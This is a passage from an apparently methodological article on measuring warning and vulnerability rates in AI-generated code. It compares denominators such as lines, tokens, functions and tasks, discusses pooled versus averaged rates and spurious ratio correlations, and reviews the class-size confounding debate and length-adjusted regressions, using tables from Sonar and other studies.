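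Per-opportunity rates are hard to measure because static analysers report the operations a program gets wrong, not the ones it gets right. Counting features is not enough, because one feature can contain several opportunities. Carlsen-Phelan's *Claude Fable 5 built a Java module in 13 minutes* describes a file-upload feature, written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, that contained at least two. The model guarded against path traversal, in which an attacker uses a filename to reach files outside the intended folder, but it stored uploads in an insecure temporary directory.

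Scenario benchmarks avoid much of this problem because researchers choose the opportunities for vulnerabilities in advance. Each task calls for an operation with a known risk, such as looking up a user in a database, and the researchers check whether the model's code handles it safely. Pearce and colleagues gave the coding assistant GitHub Copilot 89 such scenarios and found vulnerabilities in about 40 per cent of its outputs. Because the scenarios were chosen for their risk, this figure does not estimate how much everyday code is vulnerable.

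These tests still only roughly control how many opportunities a model has to introduce a vulnerability. A model might add a log message that reveals a password, or leave out the risky operation and fail the task. Benchmarks such as BaxBench therefore test security and function together.

*TOSSS* (Damie, Ertan and colleagues, 2026) shows the model a secure and a vulnerable snippet and asks it to choose between them. Each item gives the model one opportunity for error, so code length can't affect the number of opportunities. Fourteen models scored between 0.48 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. But a model might recognise a flaw and still produce it when writing code.

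### Sonar's vulnerability counts

In Sonar's tests, the number of opportunities for a vulnerability depends on the code each model chooses to write. Sabra and colleagues gave five models the same 4,442 Java tasks and ran SonarQube on every answer. According to Sonar's *Evaluation Pipeline*, about 3,900 of its Java tasks derive from real open-source projects, so they leave more room for security flaws than competition problems do. Sonar later added GPT-5-minimal, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

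| Language model | Lines of code | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 370,816 | 141 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 288,126 | 116 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 209,994 | 112 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 196,927 | 123 | 0.62 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 120,288 | 67 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-minimal | 490,010 | 60 | 0.12 |

Among the first five, ranking by vulnerabilities per line nearly reverses the ranking by total vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4's code has the most vulnerabilities but the fewest per line, while OpenCoder-8B's has the fewest vulnerabilities but the second-most per line. Both results are partly due to Claude Sonnet 4 writing three times as much code for the same tasks. Some of the gaps are also too small to interpret, since counts of 112, 116 and 123 could easily differ by chance.

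GPT-5-minimal has the fewest vulnerabilities both per line and in total. Its greater length cannot explain both results, because extra code can lower the rate per line but tends to raise the total. At the other models' rates, its 490,010 lines would have contained between 186 and 304 vulnerabilities instead of 60. OpenCoder-8B's total of 67 is close enough that the difference could be chance, but GPT-5-minimal wrote four times as much code. Either GPT-5-minimal handled risky operations more safely or it wrote fewer of them, and Sonar's figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

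Percentages of a total can also mislead here. Sonar warned that GPT-5-minimal tended to bring back classic flaws, with path traversal and injection making up 20 per cent of its vulnerabilities. That share was only 12 findings, while the other five models each had between 19 and 48 in the same category.

Newer OpenAI models also combine long programs with few vulnerabilities. Sarkar's *OpenAI GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 wrote 703,324 lines with 75 vulnerabilities per million lines, or about 53 in total. In Sarkar's *New data on code quality*, GPT-5.2 High wrote 974,379 lines with 16 highest-severity vulnerabilities per million, or about 16 in total. Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking wrote a third less code and had about 28 vulnerabilities of that severity.

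Successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus show how much the choice of measure matters. The density figures below come from Sonar's *The intelligence paradox*, Sarkar's *Claude Opus 4.7*, and Sonar's August 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5. For the first two comparisons, the change in the number of vulnerabilities is estimated from density and line totals.

| Versions compared | Lines of code | Vulnerabilities per line | Number of vulnerabilities |
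| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −11% | +55% | about +37% |
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7, two highest severities only | −41% | +77% | about +5% |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | +134% | −20% | +87% |

Both the number of vulnerabilities and the rate per line of code rose from Opus 4.5 to 4.6. From 4.6 to 4.7, which Sarkar calls a regression, the rate rose mainly because Opus 4.7 wrote much less code for the same tasks. The estimated number of serious vulnerabilities went only from 62 to 65.

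Opus 5's code had 230 vulnerabilities and Opus 4.8's had 123, but Opus 5's had fewer per line. Sonar cautions that comparing vulnerabilities per line is fair only if having more code is neither good nor bad in itself.

The mix of vulnerabilities changed along with the amount of code. Multiplying Sonar's densities by the line totals suggests that cryptography misconfigurations rose from about 17 to 94, and cases of insecure handling of system resources from about 36 to 75. All other vulnerabilities together fell from about 70 to 60, although Opus 5 wrote 2.3 times as much code. Opus 5 may have used cryptography more often or configured it less safely. Finding out which would require counting the cryptographic operations in both sets of programs.

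### Human-written and AI-generated functions

Cotroneo and colleagues compared models with people on a much larger scale. They took 285,249 Python and 221,795 Java functions from public GitHub projects and prompted three models to write each function from its documentation. The models, which are now old, were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and a version of ChatGPT from April 2023.

To account for size, they took the same number of functions from every author and counted how many were vulnerable. They reported average length separately but did not divide the findings by lines. The last column below shows the findings divided by lines, approximated from their totals and average lengths.

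| Language and author | Average lines | Vulnerability rate | Findings per 1,000 lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python, human | 12.72 | 5.6% | 7 |
| Python, ChatGPT | 6.89 | 8.0% | 20 |
| Python, DeepSeek-Coder | 5.16 | 8.0% | 27 |
| Python, Qwen2.5-Coder | 4.47 | 5.7% | 27 |
| Java, human | 13.38 | 3.0% | 4 |
| Java, ChatGPT | 8.42 | 8.2% | 16 |
| Java, DeepSeek-Coder | 6.70 | 19.6% | 52 |
| Java, Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.14 | 6.1% | 16 |

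The models wrote shorter functions than human programmers but still had higher vulnerability rates, so length can't explain the difference. Counting findings per line of code widens the gap. In Python, Qwen2.5-Coder has about the same vulnerability rate as human programmers but nearly four times as many findings per line.

The vulnerability rate is probably the fairer comparison, because each set of functions answers the same descriptions. If a description calls for one shell command, a person who adds ten lines of error handling around it hasn't made the command itself any safer.

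Human-written and model-written functions may differ in how often they run system commands directly. A programmer on an existing project can often call a helper function that runs the command elsewhere, where Semgrep would not count it against the function in the sample. A model that sees only the description and the function's first line has to write the command itself. This may help explain why Semgrep reported 13,419 command injection findings in ChatGPT's Python functions and 2,243 in the human-written ones.

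Models can also introduce opportunities for vulnerabilities by writing code that the task doesn't require. In DeepSeek-Coder's Java code, 62 per cent of the findings concerned leftover debugging code or sensitive information in log files. When these two categories are excluded from both the model and human totals, DeepSeek-Coder has 4.9 times as many findings as the humans, down from 6.6 times.

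## Dividing by lines, functions or tasks

Researchers often adjust a warning count for size by dividing it by an amount of code or a number of tasks. The choice of denominator can change which model looks better. Among the first five models in Sonar's Java tests, ranking by vulnerabilities per line nearly reversed the ranking by total vulnerabilities. When bugs and code smells were counted too, the per-line ranking was the exact reverse of the ranking by total.

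### Opposite rankings from the same programs

Sabra and colleagues counted all the SonarQube issues in five models' answers to the same 4,442 tasks. Sarkar's *How Reasoning Impacts LLM Coding Models* gives the figures for GPT-5-minimal. Issues per task is each model's total divided by 4,442.

| Language model | Lines of code | Issues | Issues per 1,000 lines | Issues per task | Issues per passing task |
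| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 370,816 | 7,225 | 19.48 | 1.63 | 2.11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 288,126 | 6,576 | 22.82 | 1.48 | 2.04 |
| GPT-4o | 209,994 | 5,476 | 26.08 | 1.23 | 1.77 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 196,927 | 5,159 | 26.20 | 1.16 | 1.89 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 120,288 | 3,903 | 32.45 | 0.88 | 1.45 |
| GPT-5-minimal | 490,010 | 13,057 | 26.65 | 2.94 | 3.90 |

Of the first five models, OpenCoder-8B has the most issues per thousand lines but the fewest per passing task, and Claude Sonnet 4 has the reverse. Across all five, the more code a model wrote, the fewer issues it had per line and the more it had per passing task.

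Both rates are special cases of

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{issues}}{\text{lines}^{E}}$$

where *E* is the length elasticity the researcher assumes. Setting *E* to zero makes no adjustment for length, which gives the same ranking as issues per task because every model had the same tasks. Setting it to one gives issues per line. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenCoder-8B tie when *E* is about 0.55. Below that OpenCoder-8B looks better, and above it Claude Sonnet 4 does.

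A straight line fitted to the logarithms of issues and lines of code for the five models has a slope of about 0.56. This is close to the tie value because these two models are at the ends of the range and largely determine the slope. Adding GPT-5-minimal raises the slope to about 0.78. Both slopes are only illustrations and can't establish which of the two models is better, because they rest on five or six points and the models differ in much more than how much they write.

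Some comparisons give the same result for any elasticity *E* between zero and one. GPT-5-minimal had 81 per cent more issues than Claude Sonnet 4 in 32 per cent more code, so it is worse per task (*E* = 0) and per line (*E* = 1). It is also worse for every value in between, because the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' adjusted rates is linear in *E*. The extra code would account for the extra issues only if the elasticity were above 2.

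Issues can also grow almost in proportion to length. Sarkar compares GPT-5 at four reasoning settings on the same tasks. Between the minimal and high settings, the amount of code rose by 48 per cent and the number of issues by 53 per cent. Issues per task rose from 2.9 to 4.5, but issues per thousand lines rose only from 26.6 to 27.5, which suggests that the high setting mostly produced more code of about the same kind.

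### Source lines and total lines

Dividing the number of warnings by lines of code shows how concentrated the warnings are. As a correction for length, it assumes that warnings increase in proportion to length, an elasticity of one. If the true elasticity is lower, longer programs get lower warning rates simply because they are longer.

Dividing by lines makes a large difference in Huang and colleagues' results for correct solutions. For o3, the average number of Pylint warnings rose from 6.41 on easy tasks to 9.71 on hard ones, while the density fell from 52.2 to 27.0 warnings per 100 source lines.

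The straight-line model from earlier, in which a program gets *a* fixed warnings plus *b* per line, explains how this can happen. Dividing it by length gives

$$\text{density} = b + \frac{a}{\text{lines}}$$

With the values already estimated for o3, the *b* term contributes 14 warnings per 100 lines at any program length. The fixed warnings add 38 per 100 lines on easy tasks but only 13 on hard ones, because the programs for hard tasks are longer.

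For all ten models that Huang and colleagues list, the number of Pylint warnings rose from easy to hard tasks, but warning density fell. Huang and colleagues conclude that greater code volume explains part of the rise. The fall in density does not show that models take more care over hard problems, because spreading a fixed number of warnings over more lines would also lower the density.

Lines are a better denominator for SonarQube's maintainability issues, which rose almost in proportion to length in o3's correct solutions. There were between 5.42 and 5.91 issues per 100 source lines at all three difficulty levels. Researchers can check how well dividing by lines works by plotting issue density against length for each model and tool. A steep downward slope suggests that dividing by lines has overcorrected, though differences between short and long tasks can also produce one.

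The rate also depends on which lines the researcher counts. On easy tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 wrote correct solutions with nearly the same number of source lines, but Gemini added far more comments and blank lines.

| Average per correct solution, easy tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 (High) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pylint warnings | 9.25 | 6.41 |
| Source lines | 12.64 | 12.29 |
| Comment lines | 11.94 | 3.59 |
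| Total lines | 34.54 | 20.16 |
| Warnings per 100 source lines | 73 | 52 |
| Warnings per 100 total lines | 27 | 32 |

Gemini has more warnings than the other model per source line but fewer per total line. The source-line figure is more informative here because the two models wrote almost the same amount of code and Gemini's had 44 per cent more warnings. Gemini's rate per total line is lower because its comments and other non-code lines enlarge the denominator.

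Dividing by source lines also has a weakness. The count excludes comments and blank lines, but Pylint can flag a comment for being too long or a blank line for containing stray spaces. This does not explain the gap between these two models, because Pylint puts both rules in its "convention" category and nearly all of Gemini's extra findings are in the "warning" category.

Published line counts are not always clearly defined. On its leaderboard, Sonar defines lines of code to include blank lines and comments, but the lines-of-code metric in SonarQube excludes them. If the totals above include comments, a model could have a low issue density partly because it writes a lot of comments.

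Even a source-line count depends on layout. A model could write this statement on one line.

```python
result = combine(first_scores, second_scores, weights)
```

It could also write the same statement on five.

```python
result = combine(
    first_scores,
    second_scores,
    weights,
)
```

If `result` is never used, both versions get one warning, but the second has one-fifth the warning density. Counting logical lines (roughly, statements) avoids this. In Huang and colleagues' averages for correct solutions, logical and source line counts differ by less than 8 per cent, so layout can't explain much of the difference between those models. Comparing the two counts may matter more for Java code that chains many calls, or for code that has been automatically formatted.

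### Tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes as a unit. Sonar lists token count as a measure of verbosity that does not depend on the programming language. Splitting the `combine` statement over five lines adds only a few tokens, so a token count is less sensitive to layout than a line count.

Dividing by tokens is more sensitive to wording than dividing by lines. Renaming `is_pass` to `exam_score_meets_pass_mark` adds tokens wherever the name appears, and every comment adds tokens too. Models from different companies also split text into tokens differently, so a researcher has to apply the same tokeniser to all the code. Dividing by tokens still assumes that warnings increase in proportion to length (an elasticity of one), with length now measured in tokens. A warning that occurs once per file therefore still counts for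 less in a longer file, as it does when dividing by lines.

Billed tokens are a poor substitute for the tokens in the program, because reasoning models generate a lot of text that never appears in the answer. In Sarkar's tests, the cost of running the benchmark rose more than eightfold between GPT-5's minimal and high settings, from $22 to $189, while the amount of code rose by 48 per cent. Dividing issues by billed tokens would make the high setting look far cleaner, mainly because it reasoned for longer.

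A parser's tokens are a better measure of code size. These are the names, operators, brackets and other symbols that make up the program, and a researcher can count them while ignoring comments and spacing. A name counts as one token each time it appears, whatever its length.

### Functions

Some rules, such as the one requiring a function docstring, can be broken once per function, so violations are best divided by the number of functions. Both exam-score solutions left every function undocumented, so this correctly gives each a missing-docstring rate of 100 per cent.

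For other warnings, a per-function rate assumes that functions are similar in size and do similar work. Splitting a 40-line function with four unused variables into two functions lowers the rate from four warnings per function to two, although the same four variables are still unused.

Splitting a function can also change the number of warnings. SonarQube flags methods whose Cognitive Complexity exceeds a set limit, and Sabra and colleagues found 422 such warnings in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code. Splitting one of those methods into two simpler ones can remove the warning, but it also adds a function to the denominator. The lower count may reflect a real gain in readability, but the larger denominator also lowers the number of warnings per function for every other rule.

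Dividing by the number of functions is also a problem for short scripts, which may have none. In the data from Huang and colleagues, Kimi-k1.6-IOI-high averaged 0.87 functions per correct solution to an easy task, so at least 13 per cent of those programs contained no function and have no defined per-function rate. Dividing total warnings by total functions gives about 5.4 warnings per function for Kimi and 4.6 for o3, but this comparison is not very meaningful. Kimi looks worse only because it wrote fewer functions. It had fewer warnings than o3 both per program (4.74 against 6.41) and per source line.

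### Tasks

Issues per task is useful for someone who has to review everything the model returns, because it counts issues in all of the code, including code that nobody asked for. This makes sense when extra code is a burden, but it treats useful input checks the same as padding. If a model adds 30 lines of validation that trigger two more warnings, the count for that task rises by two whether or not the validation prevents failures.

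The rate is also comparable across models only if every model answered every task. An empty answer gets no warnings, so including it in the denominator lowers the rate. Sonar records tasks without a usable answer separately from wrong answers, and a study that divides by tasks should also report how many had no usable answer.

As in the previous section, a model's number of findings can be estimated by multiplying its findings per line by its total lines. When models are given the same tasks, ranking them by these estimates gives the same order as ranking them by findings per task. The table shows the estimates for GPT-5.2 High and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, which wrote 974,379 and 639,465 lines respectively in Sarkar's *New data on code quality*.

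| Type of finding | Per million lines, GPT-5.2 | Per million lines, Opus 4.5 | Estimated number, GPT-5.2 | Estimated number, Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design best-practice violations | 2,293 | 2,494 | 2,234 | 1,595 |
| Resource leaks | 86 | 84 | 84 | 54 |
| Control-flow mistakes | 22 | 55 | 21 | 35 |
| Concurrency issues | 470 | 133 | 458 | 85 |

GPT-5.2 had slightly fewer design violations per line but 40 per cent more in total, so the comparison depends on whether violations are divided by lines. It had fewer control-flow mistakes and more concurrency issues on both measures. Length can't explain either of those differences if the elasticity of issue count with respect to code length is between zero and one. The concurrency gap could still come from GPT-5.2 using threads more often.

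### Passing tasks

Issues per passing task sounds like the average number of issues in a solution that works. Sonar's figure is something else. The published values follow from this calculation:

$$\text{issues per passing task} = \frac{\text{issues in all outputs}}{\text{pass rate} \times 4{,}442}$$

Claude Sonnet 4 has a pass rate of 77.04 per cent, so the denominator is 3,422 and the result is 7,225 ÷ 3,422 = 2.11. The same calculation reproduces the published value for every model in the first table and for GPT-5 at all four reasoning settings.

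The pass rate came from only 543 of the 4,442 tasks. Sonar explains that only HumanEval and MBPP, a collection of basic programming problems, come with executable tests. Sarkar's table lists 158 tasks from HumanEval and 385 from MBPP. The other 3,899 tasks are based on open-source projects, and nobody tested those answers for correctness. Sonar's leaderboard definitions nevertheless describe the pass rate as a percentage of all 4,442 tasks.

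The measure that Sabra and colleagues calculate does not match their abstract, which describes it as the number of issues in "benchmark solutions that passed the functional tests". Claude Sonnet 4 passed 77 per cent of the 543 tested tasks, or about 418. If all 7,225 issues were in those solutions, they would average 17 issues each, not 2.11. The numerator therefore includes issues in failed and untested solutions, while the denominator estimates how many tasks would have passed if the untested ones were as easy as the tested ones.

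Sonar interpreted the value for GPT-5-minimal as 3.90 issues for every correct solution, nearly double the rate of Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5-minimal's whole output did contain many issues relative to its estimated number of correct solutions, but the ratio does not show how many of those issues were in working code, which could be cleaner or dirtier than the rest.

Dividing by the pass rate can also change the order of the models. GPT-4o had more issues per task than Llama 3.2 90B (1.23 against 1.16) but fewer per passing task (1.77 against 1.89), because its pass rate was higher (69.67 per cent against 61.47 per cent). The new order is correct only if GPT-4o's pass rate was also higher by a similar margin on the 3,899 untested tasks.

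The same thing happens within GPT-5. When Sarkar raised the reasoning setting from minimal to low, total issues rose from 13,057 to 13,887, and issues per task from 2.94 to 3.13. Issues per passing task fell from 3.90 to 3.88 because the pass rate on the 543 tested tasks also rose.

A consistent measure would count issues and passes from the same set of solutions. Dividing the issues in all tested solutions by the number that passed would give the issues produced per success, including those in failed attempts. Dividing only the issues in passing solutions by that number would give the average for working code, but this correct-only scoring introduces its own selection problems.

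### Pooled rates and average rates

After choosing a denominator, a researcher still has to combine the results from many programs into one number. Huang and colleagues use a pooled rate, which divides the total warnings in a group by its total source lines, and Sonar's issues per thousand lines are also pooled. The alternative is to calculate a density for each program and then average the densities.

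The two methods can favour different models. Suppose models A and B each write one program of 10 lines and one of 90.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings in the 10-line program | 5 | 2 |
| Density of the 10-line program, per 100 lines | 50 | 20 |
| Warnings in the 90-line program | 9 | 18 |
| Density of the 90-line program, per 100 lines | 10 | 20 |
| Pooled density | 14 | 20 |
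| Average of the two densities | 30 | 20 |

Model A is better on the pooled rate and worse on the average, although both models wrote programs of the same lengths. The pooled rate weights every line equally, so the 90-line program gets nine-tenths of the weight, whereas the average weights every program equally.

The biostatisticians Keiding and Clayton, writing about comparing rates, describe this distinction as one between a ratio of averages and an average of ratios. They cite papers by Yule (1934) and Kitagawa (1964) that discuss it at length.

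A pooled rate is suitable for estimating how many warnings per thousand lines a large body of generated code will contain. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it gives longer programs more weight, so a few very long answers can dominate the result. Averaging each program's warning density describes the typical program better, but very short programs can dominate that average. A few programs like the two-line exam-score solution, which has 100 warnings per 100 lines, would raise it sharply.

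Whichever rate a researcher uses, the uncertainty should reflect the number of independent tasks rather than the number of lines. Because warnings cluster within programs, 10,000 lines from 50 tasks provide far less evidence than 10,000 lines from 1,000 tasks. One way to calculate a margin of error is to repeatedly draw whole tasks at random with replacement, recompute the rate each time, and measure how much it varies.

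### Correlations between ratios

Dividing two measurements by the same quantity can create a correlation between them. Karl Pearson described the problem in 1896. Take three sets of unrelated numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and calculate *x*/*z* and *y*/*z*. Whenever *z* is large, both ratios tend to be small, and whenever *z* is small, both tend to be large. For modest amounts of variation, the resulting correlation is approximately

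$$r = \frac{v_z^2}{\sqrt{(v_x^2 + v_z^2)(v_y^2 + v_z^2)}}$$

where each *v* is a standard deviation divided by its mean. If all three quantities vary equally in this sense, the correlation is 0.5. If *z* varies twice as much as the other two, it is 0.8.

In studies of generated code, *x* might be the number of warnings, *y* the number of comments and *z* the number of lines. Warnings per line and comments per line could then rise and fall together even if comments had nothing to do with warnings, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that commenting makes code worse.

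A similar problem affects the correlation between warning density and length, because density is the number of warnings divided by length. Suppose the number of warnings is unrelated to length, and the logarithms of the two have equal variance. The correlation between the logarithms of density and length is then −0.71, so longer programs would look cleaner.

Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, found that regressions can mislead when the outcome or a predictor is a ratio, and recommended against using ratios in regressions at all. Simulations in *Divided We Fall*, a study of research on business strategy, also produced inaccurate estimates, and the estimated relationship changed with the spread of the denominator. For code, this would mean that two benchmarks with different ranges of program length could give different results for the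 same coding habit.

Prairie and Bird (1989), in *Some misconceptions about the spurious correlation problem in the ecological literature*, argued that correlations between variables with a shared term are not automatically invalid, and that ecologists had been rejecting legitimate hypotheses by assuming they were. Their argument is sound when the ratio itself is the quantity of interest. A team that wants to know whether its most densely commented files also have the densest warnings can correlate the two densities. However, that correlation is not evidence that comments and warnings are related apart from length. To study that relationship, a researcher can use the raw counts and include length in the regression as a separate variable.

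The choice of ratio matters for one of the main conclusions of Sabra and colleagues, that a model's pass rate has no direct correlation with the quality of its code. Across their five models, pass rate has a correlation of about 0.94 with issues per task, 0.78 with issues per passing task and −0.89 with issues per thousand lines. Models with higher pass rates therefore look worse per task but better per line, mostly because they also wrote more code. Dividing by passing tasks also puts the pass rate in the denominator, which pulls that correlation downwards. Five models are too few to establish a general relationship in either direction.

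Shuffling the counts can estimate how much of the correlation between two densities comes from their shared denominator. The researcher keeps each program's length, randomly reassigns the warning and comment counts separately among the programs, and recalculates the correlation between the two densities. The average over many shuffles is the correlation to expect if the counts were unrelated to length and to each other. If there is a real relationship, the observed correlation should differ clearly from that average.

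### Uses and failures of each denominator

The table applies to complete programs written for a fixed set of tasks. Edits to existing projects need other denominators, because most of the code existed before the model started.

| Denominator | Useful for | Assumes | Misleads when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source lines | Finding how concentrated warnings are in code | Warnings grow in proportion to source lines | Many warnings occur once per file, or models lay out statements differently |
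| Total lines | Rules that also apply to comments and blank lines | Warnings grow in proportion to all lines | One model writes more comments |
| Tokens | Comparing code with different line layouts | Warnings grow in proportion to tokens, and one tokeniser covers all the code | Names or comments differ in length, or the count includes reasoning |
| Functions | Rules that apply once per function | Functions are similar in size and every program has some | One model splits its code more, or writes scripts without functions |
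| Tasks | Estimating how much a reviewer will face per answer | Every model gave a complete answer to the same tasks | Answers are missing or unfinished, or the extra code is useful |
| Passing tasks | Estimating the number of issues per success | Issues and passes come from the same set of tasks | The pass rate comes from other tasks, or readers take the result as the average for working code |

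## When the prompt or model itself changes code length

Dividing warnings by lines assumes that warnings grow in proportion to code length, which is a length elasticity of one. A regression can estimate the elasticity instead, by predicting the number of warnings from both the prompt and the length of the code. Software researchers argued around 2000 about whether to include length in such regressions, when they wanted to know whether badly structured code has more faults because of its structure or only because it is longer.

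### The dispute over class size

In object-oriented programming, a class bundles data with the functions that work on it. Researchers had proposed many metrics of class structure and validated them by showing that classes with high values were more likely to have faults. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999) pointed out in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* that large classes tend to score high on these metrics and also to have more faults, so size alone could produce the association.

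They illustrated this with invented figures for 220 classes. Of the 110 classes with many links to other classes, 91 had faults, compared with 19 of the 110 with few links. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of a fault in one group by the odds in the other, is 22.9. But once size was held constant, the number of links made no difference to the fault rate. Among large classes, 90 of the 99 with many links and 10 of the 11 with few had faults, which is 91 per cent in each group. Among small classes, the rate was 9 per cent in each group.

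El Emam and colleagues' real data came from 174 C++ classes in a telecommunications framework. The developers traced failures reported by users to 192 faults in 70 of the classes. For each metric, El Emam and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions to predict the odds that a class has a fault, one without class size and one with it. The odds ratios below are for an increase of one standard deviation in the metric.

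| Metric | Correlation with class size | Odds ratio, size ignored | Odds ratio, size included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods in the class, weighted by complexity | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Methods that a call to the class can trigger | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods added to those of the parent class | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Other classes it is linked to (coupling) | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |

All four associations lost statistical significance when class size was included in the analysis. El Emam and colleagues concluded that earlier validations might have shown little more than that large classes have more faults, and urged researchers to control for size in every future study.

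The adjusted odds ratios are very uncertain, though. For weighted methods, the reported coefficient and p-value imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.9, which includes the original 1.74. Method count and class size are closely correlated, so the data contain few of the classes that could separate their effects, namely large classes with few methods and small classes with many. The study therefore shows that the old evidence was weak, without establishing that class structure is harmless.

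*A Validation of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 1999) examined a second telecommunications system, with 85 classes, and found that 4 of 24 metrics were still associated with faults after controlling for size. One of them was coupling, which had lost its association with faults in the first system after the same control.

In *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, Evanco (2003) replied to the 2001 journal version of the first study. Evanco argued that a confounder must come causally before the design metrics, and that size does not, because nobody can measure a class's size before they can measure many of those metrics. Evanco also warned that adding size to a model of defects can make the model internally inconsistent.

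We can't reliably infer what causes what from when each variable can be measured. The job a class has to do is settled before anyone writes it, and a bigger job needs both more methods and more lines. The job is therefore a confounder, and size is a partial proxy for it. But Evanco's conclusion is also partly right, because adding ten methods to a class makes it longer. To that extent size is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

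The regression gives the same coefficients whether code size is a confounder or a mediator, so it can't show which interpretation is correct. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) has the same ambiguity. In this study, AI agents reviewed and fixed 465 proposed code changes, and the researchers scored the maintainability of the affected files from 1 to 10. With the number of changed lines held constant, each additional point was associated with 3.5 to 6.1 per cent fewer tokens. The association disappeared when they also adjusted for file size. El Emam and colleagues had interpreted a similar result as confounding. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues interpreted theirs as mediation, meaning that poorly structured code takes more tokens to review because it is in bigger files.

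### Mediation tests and partial correlation

Later researchers tried to measure how much of the association between the metrics and faults passes through size. *Does class size matter?* (Tahir, Bennin and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2014 study in which Zhou and colleagues applied the Sobel test to six open-source systems. This test estimates the indirect effect through size and compares it with its standard error. Zhou and colleagues found that size mediated the association, and they too recommended controlling for size.

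Tahir and colleagues objected that the Sobel test assumes a normal distribution, while estimates of indirect effects are often skewed. They used bootstrapping instead, which re-estimates the effect on thousands of random resamples of the data. They studied 23 Java systems with 11,444 classes and reported that size mediated the association between coupling and the number of defects in 13 of them, but the association between weighted methods and the number of defects in only two. They advised researchers to control for size only in systems where a test gives evidence that it matters.

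Tahir and colleagues probably undercounted cases of mediation, because they required the direct effect to be significant as well as the indirect one. In Mylyn, a task-management tool for programmers, the metric that counts the methods a call can trigger had a total effect of 0.00168 on defects. The indirect effect through size was 0.00171, and the direct effect was almost zero. Size accounted for the whole association, as in El Emam's data, yet they classified mediation as unlikely. They did the same for three other metrics in Mylyn. Their results therefore conflict with the earlier studies much less than their summary suggests.

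Partial correlation is a simpler way to hold size constant. It estimates the correlation that remains between two variables, *x* and *y*, after removing what each shares with a third, *z*:

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Xu and colleagues used a rank-based version for the results described earlier, with the logarithm of code length as *z*. Before the adjustment, cyclomatic complexity had a correlation of 0.39 with maintenance and 0.87 with length. If length has a correlation of about 0.42 with maintenance, the formula reduces the 0.39 to the 0.06 they report. The number of places where a component calls a language model kept its correlation of 0.38 with maintenance because it hardly depends on length.

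Partial correlation is useful for screening many metrics at once, but less useful for a prompt experiment because it measures the strength of an association rather than the number of warnings a prompt adds or removes. It also does not determine whether length is a confounder or a mediator.

### Two questions about the same prompt

In a randomised prompt experiment, length is a mediator, because the experimenter chooses the prompt.

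The total effect of the prompt is the difference in warnings between the programs written under the two prompts, whatever their lengths. The effect at fixed length is the difference there would be if the programs had the same length under both. Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) defines it as the influence of an intervention on an outcome while the mediator stays at a set level. For warning counts it can be written as

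$$E[W \mid do(T=1,\ L=\ell)] - E[W \mid do(T=0,\ L=\ell)]$$

where *W* is the number of warnings, *T* is 1 for the new prompt and 0 for the plain one, and *L* is the length. The word *do* means that the experimenter sets these values, as opposed to picking out programs that happen to have them.

A team that has to review everything the model writes needs to know the total effect on warnings, because it will have to review the warnings in the extra lines too. A researcher asking whether a prompt makes the model more careful needs something closer to the effect at fixed length.

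*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how chatbots would compare if their answers were the same length. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model judges which of two answers is better, and it tends to favour longer ones. A version of GPT-4 won 22.9 per cent of comparisons with its own standard answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3 per cent when asked for as much detail as possible. Dubois and colleagues then fitted a regression with a term for the difference in length and set that term to zero, which narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6 per cent.

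Removing the judge's preference for length makes sense because that preference is a bias. But warnings in extra code are real findings that somebody may have to deal with, so a study of code quality should report the unadjusted figure as well as the adjusted one.

The effect at fixed length can also depend on which length the researcher chooses. The straight lines estimated earlier from the results of Huang and colleagues give Qwen3-235B-A22B about one fewer warning than o3 at 12 lines of code, but about three more at 40.

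### A regression with length included

A common model for the number of warnings is

$$\log E[\text{warnings}] = \alpha + \beta T + \gamma \log L$$

The constant *α* sets the overall level of warnings, *γ* is the length elasticity, and *β* measures the difference between prompts at equal length. Because the model uses natural logarithms, the new prompt multiplies the expected number of warnings by *e*<sup>*β*</sup> for code of the same length.

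The model uses the logarithm of length because, as Tahir and colleagues explain, entering length directly would make the expected count grow exponentially with length. If every line has the same small chance of a fault, the count should grow in proportion to length. The model with log *L* allows this when *γ* is one, and slower growth when *γ* is smaller. A single *γ* is still an approximation, since warnings that appear regardless of length make the elasticity lower in short programs than in long ones.

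Some researchers fix *γ* at one instead of estimating it. Statisticians call a term with a fixed coefficient an offset. Moving log *L* to the left-hand side shows what this does:

$$\log \frac{E[\text{warnings}]}{L} = \alpha + \beta T$$

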